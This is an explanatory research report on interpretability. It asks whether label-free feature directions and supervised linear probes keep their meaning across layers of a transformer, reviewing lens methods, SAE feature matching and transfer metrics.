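# Do Unsupervised Feature Directions Generalize Across Layers Better Than Supervised Probes?

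## What are feature directions and probes, and what does it mean for one to work across layers?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. As it processes the text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can often use very simple tools to read a concept from these activations, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful. The usual tool is a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The weights form a vector, which defines a direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers can get such a direction from examples that people have labelled, or from the activations alone.

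A few hundred labelled examples are enough to fit a probe, and each reading then takes a single matrix multiplication, so probes are practical for monitoring running models (Tsatsos, 2026, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*). But each direction comes from one layer, and a model has dozens. This report examines the conjecture that directions found without labels keep their meaning at other layers better than supervised probes do. Testing it takes care because people use "works across layers" to mean several different things.

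### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, the embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B). Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each token separately. Neither block replaces the token's vector. Each one reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. After layer ℓ it is

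x_ℓ = x_0 + Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_ℓ,

where x_0 is the embedding and Δ_k is whatever layer k added.

The residual stream vector has the same length at every layer (4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B), so a direction found at layer 10 can be applied at layer 20. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the stream unless a later layer actively deletes it. They saw hints that some MLP neurons and attention heads do this by reading a component and writing its negative. The individual coordinates have no special status, because the model would behave the same if the whole stream were rotated along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. That is a good reason to look for concepts along arbitrary directions rather than in single coordinates, but it leaves open whether a given concept keeps the same direction across layers.

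### Concepts as directions

To call a concept a direction is to say that the model represents it by how far the stream extends along one particular vector. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, write the stream in a given context as

x = αd + η,

where d is the concept's direction, α is the strength of the concept in that context, and η is everything else. To read the concept, one takes a vector w of length one and computes the dot product w·x: multiply matching coordinates and add. This is projection, and the result is the concept's score. If d also has length one and w equals d, the score comes to α + w·η. It is clean only when everything else in the stream lies nearly perpendicular to w.

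Later layers can therefore change most of the residual stream without affecting the score, since changes perpendicular to w don't alter it. They can also make the score unreliable by writing a large amount of something unrelated to the concept along w.

### Four ways to find a direction

Supervised probes go back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which fitted a separate linear classifier to the labels at each layer of image-recognition networks. For a yes-or-no concept, the usual choice is logistic regression, which turns w·x + b into a probability and adjusts the weights w and the offset b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. Because each layer has its own probe, high accuracy at every layer shows that the information is available throughout the network, but not whether a single direction would have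 worked at every layer.

A mean difference is simpler still. It is the average activation of the positive examples minus the average activation of the negative ones. Computing it involves no optimisation, but it does require labels to sort the examples into two groups. The literature uses the term "unsupervised" loosely here. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, applies it to a mean difference computed from 250 sentence pairs per concept, where one sentence in each pair expresses the concept and the other does not. Following that usage would mean counting evidence for supervised directions as support for the conjecture that unsupervised ones generalize better. The mean difference does not correct for how activations vary among examples with the same label. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, treat it as one end of a continuous family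 of directions, with a fully corrected discriminant direction near the other end.

The first principal component is the direction along which a set of activations varies most. It can be computed from activations alone, but it won't necessarily match the concept a researcher cares about. Its sign is also arbitrary, so someone still has to check which end indicates that the concept is present. Some principal-component methods do use labels. A common variant takes the principal component of the differences between paired positive and negative examples. Henry found this variant nearly equivalent to the mean difference, with average accuracy differing by about 0.007 or less across 102 combinations of concept and model.

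A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, learns a whole dictionary of directions at once. It is a small network that rebuilds each activation vector from a few active features:

f_i = σ(e_i·x + c_i)

x̂ = b + f_1d_1 + f_2d_2 + … + f_nd_n

The first equation, the encoder, projects the stream onto the encoder direction e_i, adds an offset c_i, and applies a function σ that sets most features to zero. The second, the decoder, sums the decoder directions d_i, each weighted by how active its feature is. Training pushes the reconstruction x̂ towards x. In the default set-up of *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024), the dictionary holds 64 times as many features as the stream has dimensions, and at most 32 are active at a time. The encoder direction detects a feature, and the decoder direction is what the feature adds to the reconstruction. The two can differ,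 so reading a concept from the stream requires the encoder direction.

SAEs are trained without labels, but people tend to use labels afterwards to decide which of many thousands of features represents a concept. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters. It tested 500 concepts at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and scored every method by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, where guessing gives 0.5. SAEs averaged 0.695 when the feature was chosen because its existing description named the concept. Using labelled examples to choose the feature from the same dictionary raised the average to 0.917.

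| Direction | How one obtains it | Labels needed to fit it? | Mean AUROC in Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | Fit weights that predict the label | Yes | 0.940 |
| Mean difference | Subtract one class average from the other | Yes | 0.942 |
| Principal component | Find the direction of greatest variance | No | 0.652 |
| SAE feature | Learn a sparse dictionary that rebuilds activations | No | 0.695, or 0.917 if labels choose the feature |

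The principal component in this test was computed from only the positive examples, which requires some labels, but using all the examples made no significant difference.

### Three meanings of "works across layers"

Suppose someone has a direction from layer 10 and wants to know whether it works at layer 20.

The strictest test is *unchanged transfer*, which projects the layer-20 stream onto the layer-10 vector and checks whether the scores still separate positive from negative examples. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) runs this kind of test for every pair of layers in a model, giving a grid of training layers against test layers.

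*Mapped transfer* allows a correction first. One runs ordinary text through the model, records both layers, and fits a matrix M and an offset b such that x_10 ≈ Mx_20 + b. The layer-10 score is then

w·x_10 ≈ w·(Mx_20 + b) = (Mᵀw)·x_20 + w·b,

so the vector to use at layer 20 is Mᵀw, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. Sadeghi and Becker carry probes from one model to another by this rule, and the algebra is the same for two layers of one model. Similar maps can carry steering vectors and the weights of entire SAEs between models, as *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) describes. No concept labels go into the map, but it can align only what the text exercises. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, fit a pure rotation on 600 unlabelled sentences, and a map from that many sentences covers at most 599 of the stream's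 several thousand dimensions.

Under *matched firing*, a feature at layer 10 and a feature at layer 20 count as the same if they are active on the same inputs, regardless of their vectors. Crosscoders, introduced in a research note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, build this idea into the dictionary by reading and writing several layers together. A crosscoder feature has a single activation but a separate decoder vector for each layer (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). A shared dictionary entry is still weak evidence that a feature spans layers. *fmxcoders* reports that in standard crosscoders only one or two layers, on average, effectively drive a feature's activation, although the decoder weights are spread evenly over all the layers.

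These tests can disagree sharply, as an invented example with just two coordinates of the stream shows. The concept is "the text mentions a lighthouse". At layer 10, the coordinates are (2, 0) for sentences about a lighthouse and (0, 0) for all others. At layer 15, an MLP detects the 2 and adds (−2, 2), so from then on lighthouse sentences have (0, 2) and the rest still have (0, 0). An SAE at layer 10 learns a feature along (1, 0), and an SAE at layer 20 learns one along (0, 1). The two features fire on exactly the same sentences, so they pass the matched-firing test perfectly. Yet at layer 20 the layer-10 direction gives every sentence a score of zero, which is no better than guessing. An alignment map would fix this if the unlabelled text used to fit it mentioned lighthouses often enough for the map to capture the change. If the MLP had instead added (0, 2), leaving the first coordinate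 unchanged, the layer-10 direction would still have worked without a map.

Matched firing is also not a fair way to compare unsupervised feature directions with supervised probes. Logistic probes trained separately at layers 10 and 20 will also fire on much the same inputs, because both were trained on the same labels. A fair comparison has to take a vector from one layer and test it at the other.

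### Measuring what survives

Cosine similarity measures how far a direction has turned between layers. For two vectors of length one, it is their dot product, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. A cosine of 0.3 between directions from two layers is therefore far above chance, even though the directions are about 73 degrees apart.

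A direction may turn by a moderate angle without losing accuracy. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compared a mean difference with the weight vector of a probe at each of a model's 28 layers. The average cosine was 0.85, or about 32 degrees, yet both directions started with an AUROC above 0.99 and reached perfect separation in later layers. Tsatsos found something similar between models. Further training turned the mean difference between safe and unsafe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC of a probe carried over unchanged changed by less than 0.03 on the main test set. A cosine alone therefore cannot show that a direction has stopped working, so one has to measure the direction's performance at the new layer.

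AUROC does that, but it depends only on how the examples rank, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it (the term w·b above drops out). After such a shift, a monitor that raises an alarm at a fixed threshold can raise false alarms or miss cases even though its AUROC is unchanged.

To compare directions that start from different levels, one can take the share of above-chance performance that survives the move, where "native" means at the layer the direction came from:

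retained share = (transferred AUROC − 0.5) / (native AUROC − 0.5)

A probe that scores an AUROC of 0.90 at its own layer and 0.80 at another retains 75% of its above-chance AUROC (0.30/0.40). Zero means that the transferred direction performs at chance, and a negative value means that it tends to rank negative examples above positive ones. Sadeghi and Becker use a similar measure for transfer between models, but divide by the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. The equivalent for layers compares the transferred probe with one trained at the new layer. If that new probe scored 0.85, the share would be 0.30/0.35, or 86%.

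The retained share can make a weak direction look better than a strong one, even when the weak direction is still the worse detector at the new layer. In the averages from Wu and colleagues, a logistic probe starts at 0.940 and an SAE feature at 0.695. If the probe lost half of its above-chance performance, it would still score 0.72 at the new layer, while the feature would score 0.695 even if it lost nothing.

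### The conjecture in two forms

The weak form of the claim is that a direction found without labels keeps more of its performance than a supervised probe for the same concept when each is moved to another layer, with or without an alignment map. Performance kept is measured as a share of the above-chance performance at the original layer. The strong form is that the unsupervised direction, with no map, detects the concept at the new layer with a higher AUROC than the supervised probe does.

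The intuitive argument that unsupervised directions generalize better across layers starts from the shared sum. If many layers read a concept along one vector, changing that vector would disrupt all of them. An SAE should tend to find such vectors because it must reconstruct whole activations from a few parts, whereas a probe can use anything at its own layer that correlates with the label. Saurez and colleagues prove a related result, that a concept read by a linear interface must occupy the same subspace in every context, but their result is about different contexts, not different layers.

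There are also reasons to doubt that unsupervised directions generalize better across layers. An SAE trained at layer 10 is fitted to that layer, just as a probe is, and its training objective doesn't involve any other layer. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) treats it as normal for a direction to change with depth, and when Lawson and colleagues trained one SAE on all layers together, they found that for a given token a feature was often active at a single layer. Any difference in generalization may also come from something other than the use of labels. The mean difference uses labels but skips the covariance correction, so if it generalizes well across layers where logistic probes do not, the correction is a more likely cause than the labels.

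## Does the residual stream keep the same coordinates from layer to layer?

A direction can change meaning from one layer to the next, even though each layer only adds to the vector it receives. In the lighthouse example, an MLP moved a concept from one coordinate to another by adding a vector. Most of the evidence on how often trained models do this comes from *lenses*, methods that decode an intermediate layer into predictions of the next token.

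### The logit lens

A language model turns its final residual stream into a prediction in three steps. First, it normalizes the vector to a standard size. Then it multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix W_U, which holds one vector u_v for each token v in the vocabulary, so each token's score, or logit, is the dot product of u_v with the normalized stream. Finally, softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

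In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist put GPT-2's intermediate layers through the same steps, in a post titled *interpreting GPT: the logit lens*. Applied to the stream after layer ℓ, the logit lens is

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(x_ℓ)).

The logit lens needs no training. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe it as an approximation in which everything the later layers add to x_ℓ is replaced with zero. This works reasonably well on GPT-2, where nostalgebraist found that the decoded probabilities approach the model's final answer fairly steadily with depth.

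The logit lens tests whether directions from the last layer work unchanged in earlier layers. For GPT-2, it tests about 50,000 directions, one for each token in the vocabulary. If each layer used its own coordinates, the dot products would be close to random, and so would the decoded words.

The lens worked much worse on other models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even with a variant of the lens that keeps the model's last layer. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top prediction at more than half of the layers was often the current input token rather than a plausible next token. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) reports how often the lens's top prediction matched the model's final one in eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They matched at about 1%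 of positions in roughly the first fifth of the layers, 3–10% in the middle three fifths, and 30–50% in the last fifth.

However, a low score could mean either that later layers move the content to other directions or that the model has not yet computed its answer.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens to correct for changes of coordinates. It inserts a learned matrix A_ℓ and offset b_ℓ before the usual decoding:

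p_ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓx_ℓ + b_ℓ)).

The pair (A_ℓ, b_ℓ) is called a translator. The matrix A_ℓ converts layer ℓ's coordinates into those of the last layer, and the offset b_ℓ approximates what the later layers add on average. Each layer has its own translator, and the model's weights stay frozen while the translators are trained.

Training starts from the identity matrix, so the translator begins as a plain logit lens. It then adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's final prediction p_L and the lens's prediction, averaged over ordinary text:

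KL(p_L ‖ p_ℓ) = Σ_v p_L(v) log [p_L(v) / p_ℓ(v)].

This is zero only when the two distributions assign the same probability to every token. The full procedure takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each and needs no labels, because the target is the model's own output.

This is mapped transfer from the last layer to an earlier one, using a map fitted to the model's predictions rather than its activations. Ignoring normalization, it gives each token v its own reading direction at each layer, A_ℓᵀu_v. Lawson and colleagues passed activations through such translators, then trained one version of their multi-layer SAE on the results.

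The tuned lens predicted the output much better than the logit lens across the models tested, and with far less bias. To measure bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large body of text, once for the lens and once for the final layer, and took the KL divergence between the two averages. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens had a bias of around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, which means it gave tokens the model favours 16 to 32 times too little probability, on a geometric average. By the same measure, the final layers of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a model 75 times larger, differ by only 0.0068 bits.

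A bias of that size can arise even if no direction has rotated. If the later layers always add roughly the same vector, leaving it out shifts each token's score by a roughly fixed amount, which b_ℓ alone can correct.

### Drift with depth, and one layer's translator at another

Better evidence of changing coordinates comes from covariance matrices, which record how much each coordinate varies across tokens and which coordinates vary together. Belrose and colleagues computed one for every layer of Pythia 12B and measured the cosine similarity between pairs of matrices, treating each matrix as a list of numbers. After they removed two extreme coordinates, similarity fell smoothly as the distance between layers grew. The final layer's covariance often differed sharply from those before it.

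But a particular direction can stay the same even when the covariance changes. Suppose two coordinates have variances 1 and 0 at layer 10, and a later layer writes to the second coordinate, so that the variances are 1 and 3 at layer 20. The similarity of the two covariance matrices is only 0.32, but a concept stored in the first coordinate is unchanged.

The most direct test in the paper applies a translator at a layer it did not come from. For every pair of layers ℓ and ℓ′ in Pythia 12B, the researchers ran layer ℓ′'s stream through layer ℓ's translator and measured the cross-entropy, the average penalty for giving the correct next token a low probability. Subtracting the translator's loss at its home layer gives the *transfer penalty*:

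penalty(ℓ → ℓ′) = loss(translator ℓ on x_ℓ′) − loss(translator ℓ on x_ℓ).

Most penalties were low, especially between nearby layers. They were higher where covariances differed more (the rank correlation between penalty and covariance similarity was −0.78). Moving a translator from a layer with the two extreme coordinates to one without them produced a larger penalty than the reverse, perhaps because translators trained with those coordinates depend on them.

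Low penalties are evidence that neighbouring layers share coordinates, since one set of reading directions works for both. But the penalty also depends on how much information each layer contains about the next token, and later layers usually contain more. Moving a translator to a later layer can therefore lower its loss even if some directions have changed, and moving it to an earlier layer can raise its loss even if none have. Subtracting the loss of the new layer's own translator would separate the two effects. The penalty is also averaged over all tokens of ordinary text, so a direction for a rare concept, such as an intention to deceive, could stop working altogether and barely affect it.

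### Growing vectors and very large coordinates

The length of the residual stream vector can distort comparisons between layers. Lombardo and colleagues found that each layer's update is nearly perpendicular to the stream it is added to. Adding perpendicular vectors adds their squared lengths, so the stream tends to get longer with depth. The updates also grow, by up to ten times in the last layers.

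As the residual stream grows, cosine similarity can make layers look less alike than they are. If a stream has length 1 and later layers add a perpendicular vector of length 3, the cosine between the old and new streams is 0.32. The projection onto the old direction is still exactly 1, so a probe reading that direction would give the same score. Cosine similarity can also hide a change when the stream is already long. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 to a stream of length 10 leaves a cosine of 0.995, even if the added vector contains the whole answer. Normalization divides the stream by its total length, so it shrinks a component that stayed the same while the rest of the stream grew.

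A few coordinates cause similar trouble. The architecture gives no coordinate special status, but in trained models some, called *rogue dimensions*, vary far more than the rest. A related term, *massive activations*, refers to individual values that are orders of magnitude larger than the others. In Pythia 12B, two extreme coordinates appear at layer 4, and they dominated the covariance until Belrose and colleagues removed them.

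A single large coordinate can make the cosine similarity between two layers' vectors misleadingly high or low, depending on where the large values are. Suppose each vector has 4,096 coordinates, one with the value 200 in both layers and the rest around 1 in magnitude. Even if the ordinary coordinates are unrelated, the cosine is 0.91. If the ordinary coordinates are identical but one layer has zero in place of the 200, the cosine is only 0.30.

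Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, observed several of these effects in vision-language models, which feed an image into a language model as a series of "visual tokens". They compared each token's vector at successive layers with its vector at the input. For text tokens, the cosine similarity often fell below 0.4 by layer 4, while for visual tokens it often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers. They take this to mean that visual tokens already resemble partly processed text when they enter the language model. But the visual tokens' vectors were also longer than those of text tokens, often by a factor of 10 to 100, and an update of ordinary size barely changes the direction of a vector that long. The longest visual tokens had larger values across all their coordinates, so the extra length did not come from a few rogue dimensions.

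LATENTLENS describes a visual token by finding the text-token vectors, taken from several layers, that have the highest cosine similarity to it. In three models it performed badly at some layers because a handful of text vectors were the nearest neighbours of most visual tokens, whatever the image showed. Standardizing every coordinate, separately for images and text, removed these false matches. The share of visual tokens with a sensible description then stayed at roughly 50–80% across all layers, so the apparent loss of meaning at some layers was partly due to the scale of the coordinates.

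### Translating a state or predicting an answer

A more serious problem with using the tuned lens to measure shared coordinates is that its translators are trained to match the model's final output, so they can learn more than a change of coordinates. Suppose a layer represents "France" and "capital of", but the model has not yet retrieved "Paris". A translator can learn to map the "France" direction to the "Paris" direction because that improves its predictions. The lens would then show an answer that the layer does not contain.

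This affects how to interpret the high accuracy of learned lenses in early layers. Lombardo and colleagues trained tuned lenses on their eight models and found that, after the first layer, the lens's top guess matched the model's final choice at 20–33% of positions. They conclude that the prediction is present from the start, hidden among overlapping directions. But the stream at that depth contains little beyond the identity of the current token. A matrix that maps each token to its most common successor would get some of those guesses right even if the stream held no prediction to translate.

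Belrose and colleagues checked whether the tuned lens relies on the same directions as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they searched for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed the same directions from the model's residual stream. The effects on the lens and the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction mattered greatly to the lens but little to the model. So the lens reads information that the model uses. But the translator could still carry out steps that the model leaves to later layers, since the translator and those layers would depend on the same inputs.

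### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the output when a model works through intermediate steps that it never writes down. The paper's alternative, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change at one layer affects the final layer, without training a matrix to make predictions.

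A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it records how much each coordinate of the final stream moves when one nudges each coordinate at layer ℓ. The researchers computed it for many token positions in 1,000 prompts, including the effect on later tokens, and averaged the results into one matrix per layer:

J_ℓ = average of ∂x_L(t′) / ∂x_ℓ(t), over prompts and positions t′ ≥ t.

The lens then decodes J_ℓx_ℓ in the usual way. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the result is the logit lens, so the gap between the two methods indicates how far coordinates have changed. In Claude models, the two agreed closely in the last several layers but diverged in earlier ones, where only the Jacobian lens recovered meaningful words. Even so, Gurnee and colleagues found that the logit lens captured much of the same structure, somewhat less reliably, so a good part of the coordinate system carries over from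 layer to layer.

In one test, a model had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. The Jacobian lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" in early layers, then "nine", then "seven", and in the final layers the next piece of the copied sentence. A lens that gives the model's eventual output at every layer would miss this sequence.

They also compared the lens's token vectors between layers and found three blocks: roughly the first third of the model, a long middle stretch, and a few layers at the end. Within the middle block, the tokens keep their arrangement relative to one another, but the arrangement as a whole may rotate from layer to layer, so the coordinates may not be fixed. The comparison method, centered kernel alignment, can't detect such a rotation because it uses only the similarities among the vectors within each layer.

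The averaging brings its own limits, which Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out. For a direction v of length one, they write the strength of its average effect as a product:

‖J_ℓv‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v).

The factor a(v) is the typical size of v's effect on the final layer. The other two factors, ρ_τ and ρ_c, lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistent that effect is across later token positions and across contexts, respectively. If a direction pushes the output one way in half of all contexts and the opposite way in the rest, ρ_c is zero and the lens misses the direction, even though the model uses it every time. The Jacobian lens therefore favours directions with a stable effect, and its success with them is weak evidence about a typical direction.

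The lens may miss most of a model's content. Gurnee and colleagues found that a few dozen of its token vectors accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the residual stream, and that only a small fraction of SAE features had decoder directions aligned with those vectors. In the first third of the model, the readings were mostly noise, which could mean that the lens fails there or that there is nothing of this kind to read. The method also may not suit every model. A LessWrong post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, reports a failed attempt to reproduce it on the model where the logit lens first worked.

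### When correcting the coordinates doesn't help

Two studies from 2026 report cases where a tuned lens does not fix most of the logit lens's failures, though it should if changing coordinates were their main cause. Krojer and colleagues trained tuned lenses on about 1.15 million visual tokens for each of four model pairs. They then used GPT-5 to judge how many visual tokens had a sensible description among the top five words.

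| Method | OLMo-7B with CLIP images | Qwen2-7B with SigLIP images | LLaMA3-8B with DINOv2 images | LLaMA3-8B with SigLIP images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 34.3% | 10.8% | 7.2% | 7.1% |
| Tuned lens | 25.2% | 7.4% | 6.4% | 8.9% |
| LATENTLENS | 72.3% | 74.3% | 77.4% | 62.3% |

The tuned lens made three of the four pairs worse. The vectors did contain the meaning, since comparing them with text vectors from intermediate layers revealed it. The problem is probably the tuned lens's target. These models learned to predict the words of a caption, and their training never scored their outputs at the image positions. A translator that reproduces those outputs therefore won't necessarily describe the image. This makes the result weak evidence that the coordinates stay the same.

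Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied function vectors, which are directions that make a model perform a task when added to its residual stream. Each was the mean difference between activations on prompts with worked examples and prompts without them. Adding the vector for "name the capital of this country" to Llama-3.1-8B raised accuracy to 0.88. But in the unsteered model, the logit lens ranked the right answer in its top ten tokens at most 5.6% of the time at any layer. Nadaf found this kind of gap between steering and logit-lens accuracy in 14 combinations of task and model, and a version of the tuned lens closed it in only one. He concludes that changing coordinates cannot explain the gaps.

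The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. His translator could stretch and shift each coordinate separately but could not mix them, so it could not undo a rotation or repair the lighthouse example. The same limit affects his finding that Gemma-2 needs almost no correction. The translator reduced the mismatch with Gemma's final layer by only 2.8%. The coordinates might already agree, or they might differ by a rotation that this kind of translator cannot undo.

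Some of the gaps may have little to do with coordinates. For the capital-city task, the best reading, 5.6%, came from layer 32, the model's last layer. At that layer the logit lens gives the model's own output, so a change of coordinates can't explain the low reading. The model itself was unlikely to name the capital without the function vector.

### A shared working subspace

Another approach is to ask whether layers use the same *subspace*, the set of all combinations of a limited number of directions. Lombardo and colleagues defined a subspace for each layer by the directions in which its translator makes its largest corrections, then measured how well the subspaces of neighbouring layers align. On average, alignment rose over the first 20% of the layers, stayed nearly level for the next 59%, and fell over the last 21%. The level stretch was longer in deeper models, while the stretches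 at either end stayed about the same size. Some of the fall at the end could be an artefact, because a translator close to the output has little left to correct, so its largest corrections may be arbitrary.

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) reports a stronger result for one small model. Oskin trained the model himself using the design of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream. The model uses only about a quarter of those dimensions, roughly 190, and it uses the same quarter at every layer. This is some of the best evidence for common coordinates, since we wouldn't expect layers with unrelated coordinates to use the same quarter. The result doesn't show whether much larger models do the same.

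Two layers can share a subspace without representing a concept in the same direction. In the lighthouse example, both layers use the same plane, so a subspace measure would rate them as identical, yet the concept has rotated by 90 degrees within it. Restricting directions to a smaller subspace also does little to align them. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.036, and confining both to the same 190 dimensions raises that only to about 0.07.

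Writing a vector into the stream and measuring how much of it survives makes it easier to see what happens to individual directions. In Oskin's model, a vector written before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction at the output, while one written in the last third of the layers kept up to eight tenths. Most of the loss occurred in the bottom two layers, because they move the input token's information to other directions. Between these layers and the top layer, a vector largely stayed in the coordinates in which it was written. Vectors written in later layers generally survived better, but those written at the top layer survived less well.

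Much of the change between layers may be the same for every input. Oskin found that about three quarters of what a layer adds to the stream is a fixed linear function of what it received, regardless of what the model is about to predict. If M is the matrix of that function, adding this part to the stream turns a direction d into d + Md. A linear alignment map can undo this change as long as the layer preserves the information. The remaining quarter depends on the input in ways that a single matrix cannot capture.

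The choice of coordinates can also determine whether a connection between layers is detectable. Oskin looked at pairs of components in the middle of the model where one writes a vector that the other reads. When he described the written vector in the output layer's coordinates and the reading vector in its own layer's coordinates, the expected relationship was absent (correlation −0.02). When he used the reading layer's coordinates for both, the correlation for the same pairs rose to 0.28.

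## Do features found without labels reappear at other layers?

Suppose researchers train one SAE at layer 10 of a model and another at layer 11. Each learns thousands of features in an arbitrary order, and nothing in the training links the two sets. If concepts keep stable directions across layers, many features in the first set should have a recognisable counterpart in the second. Researchers can look for counterparts by comparing when the features fire or how similar their vectors are.

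### Features that fire together

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small, using existing SAEs with 24,576 features at each of its 12 layers. They computed the correlation between the activations of every pair of features in adjacent layers, and counted a feature as "passed through" if its correlation with some feature in the next layer was at least 0.95. They chose this threshold by reading descriptions of paired features and judging how high the correlation had to be before both features meant the same thing.

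By this standard, more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to 80% in the later layers. Some features lasted. One that fires on the word "panic" had a close counterpart at every step through the first six layers, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99.

Other features seem to combine. In an example resembling a logical AND, when a layer-2 feature for Estonia fired, two layer-1 features had almost always fired too, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names such as those in Estonia. In an example resembling OR, a layer-1 feature for the word "Life" fired almost every time either of two layer-0 features did, one for organisations with "Life" in their name and one for terms like "Half-Life". Features can also become more specialised. A layer-2 feature responded to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related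 layer-4 feature responded mainly to evidence in court.

When a feature splits or merges between layers, it can vanish from the SAE dictionary while a detector built on its original direction keeps working. Balcells and colleagues looked for vanished features in the part of the next layer's stream that its SAE failed to reconstruct. They projected this error onto each missing feature's decoder direction, found no sign of the feature, and concluded that such features probably no longer exist downstream. But this check would miss any direction that the SAE reconstructs fully. For example, if three narrower features at the next layer together rebuild everything along the old direction, the error there is zero, yet projecting the whole stream onto that direction would still give the old score.

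### Features with similar vectors

Comparing activations takes a lot of data. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, developed a method called SAE Match that needs only the SAEs' weights. It reorders the second dictionary so that the paired vectors are as close as possible. For the decoder vectors d_i of layers A and B, it looks for the reordering π that minimizes

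Σ_i ‖d_i(A) − d_π(i)(B)‖².

The full method also includes the encoder vectors and offsets. It gives every feature exactly one partner and uses standard algorithms for assignment problems to find the best pairing.

SAE Match also has to account for residual stream vectors growing longer with depth. Balagansky and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Each feature in these SAEs stays at zero until its input exceeds a learned threshold θ_i. The thresholds rise with depth, roughly in step with the stream's length. SAE Match multiplies each decoder vector by θ_i and divides the corresponding encoder vector by it. This step, called folding, leaves the SAE's output unchanged but gives the vectors lengths that reflect the scale of their layer, and it improved the matches.

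Balagansky and colleagues had GPT-4o mini judge the matches by comparing published descriptions of the features in Gemma 2 2B. It rated almost none of the pairs in the first layers as having the same meaning, but the share rose after layer 10. When they matched features from layers 10, 12 and 20 with those of all later layers, similarity in meaning declined gradually and remained significant for about five layers. The choice of SAEs may partly explain the poor early results. In the first five layers, the average number of active features per token ranged from 59 to 141, and one-to-one pairing works badly when one dictionary uses twice as many features as the other. SAEs with similar numbers of active features gave better reconstructions.

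A further experiment tested whether matched features could replace a layer. The researchers encoded the stream at one layer, swapped each active feature for its partner at the next layer, and rebuilt the stream there with the next layer's decoder. From layer 10 on, skipping a layer this way did little harm to the model's predictions. However, a simpler baseline, which kept every vector unchanged and rebuilt the next layer's stream with the current layer's decoder, did just as well at those depths and better in the early layers. Over a single step, the current layer's directions therefore described the next layer at least as well as their matched partners did.

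SAE Match has to pair every feature with another, even if no good match exists. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) drops this requirement. For each feature in the stream after a layer, the method finds the decoder vector with the highest cosine similarity in each of three dictionaries, which cover the stream before the layer, the attention output, and the MLP output. A close match in the earlier stream alone suggests that the layer passed the feature on. If the attention or MLP output also has a close match, the layer probably modified the feature, and if only those outputs do, the layer probably created it. When all three similarities are low, the feature's origin remains unexplained. Repeating the search layer by layer gives a "flow graph" of a feature's possible ancestors.

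The researchers then checked which of the matched features were active on the same token. In Gemma 2 2B, the most common result was that none were, and they suggest sporadic activations or matching errors as the cause. In the last ten layers, a growing share of features had an active match only in the earlier residual stream, and after layer 18 fewer had one only in the MLP output, so these layers seem to create fewer new features. The matches do have a causal effect on later features, since removing the closest match from the stream switched off the later feature more often than removing one chosen at random from the five closest.

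Long chains of matches are harder to trust. One flow graph starts from a layer-12 feature for mentions of London and leads back to features about fashion in the first half of the model. Laptev and colleagues take this to explain an earlier finding that amplifying the London feature produces text about fashion and exhibitions. But small errors at each step could also lead a chain from one topic to another. In the SAE Match experiments, combining several one-layer matches gave results that agreed with direct matching when the layers were close together but diverged from it when they were farther apart.

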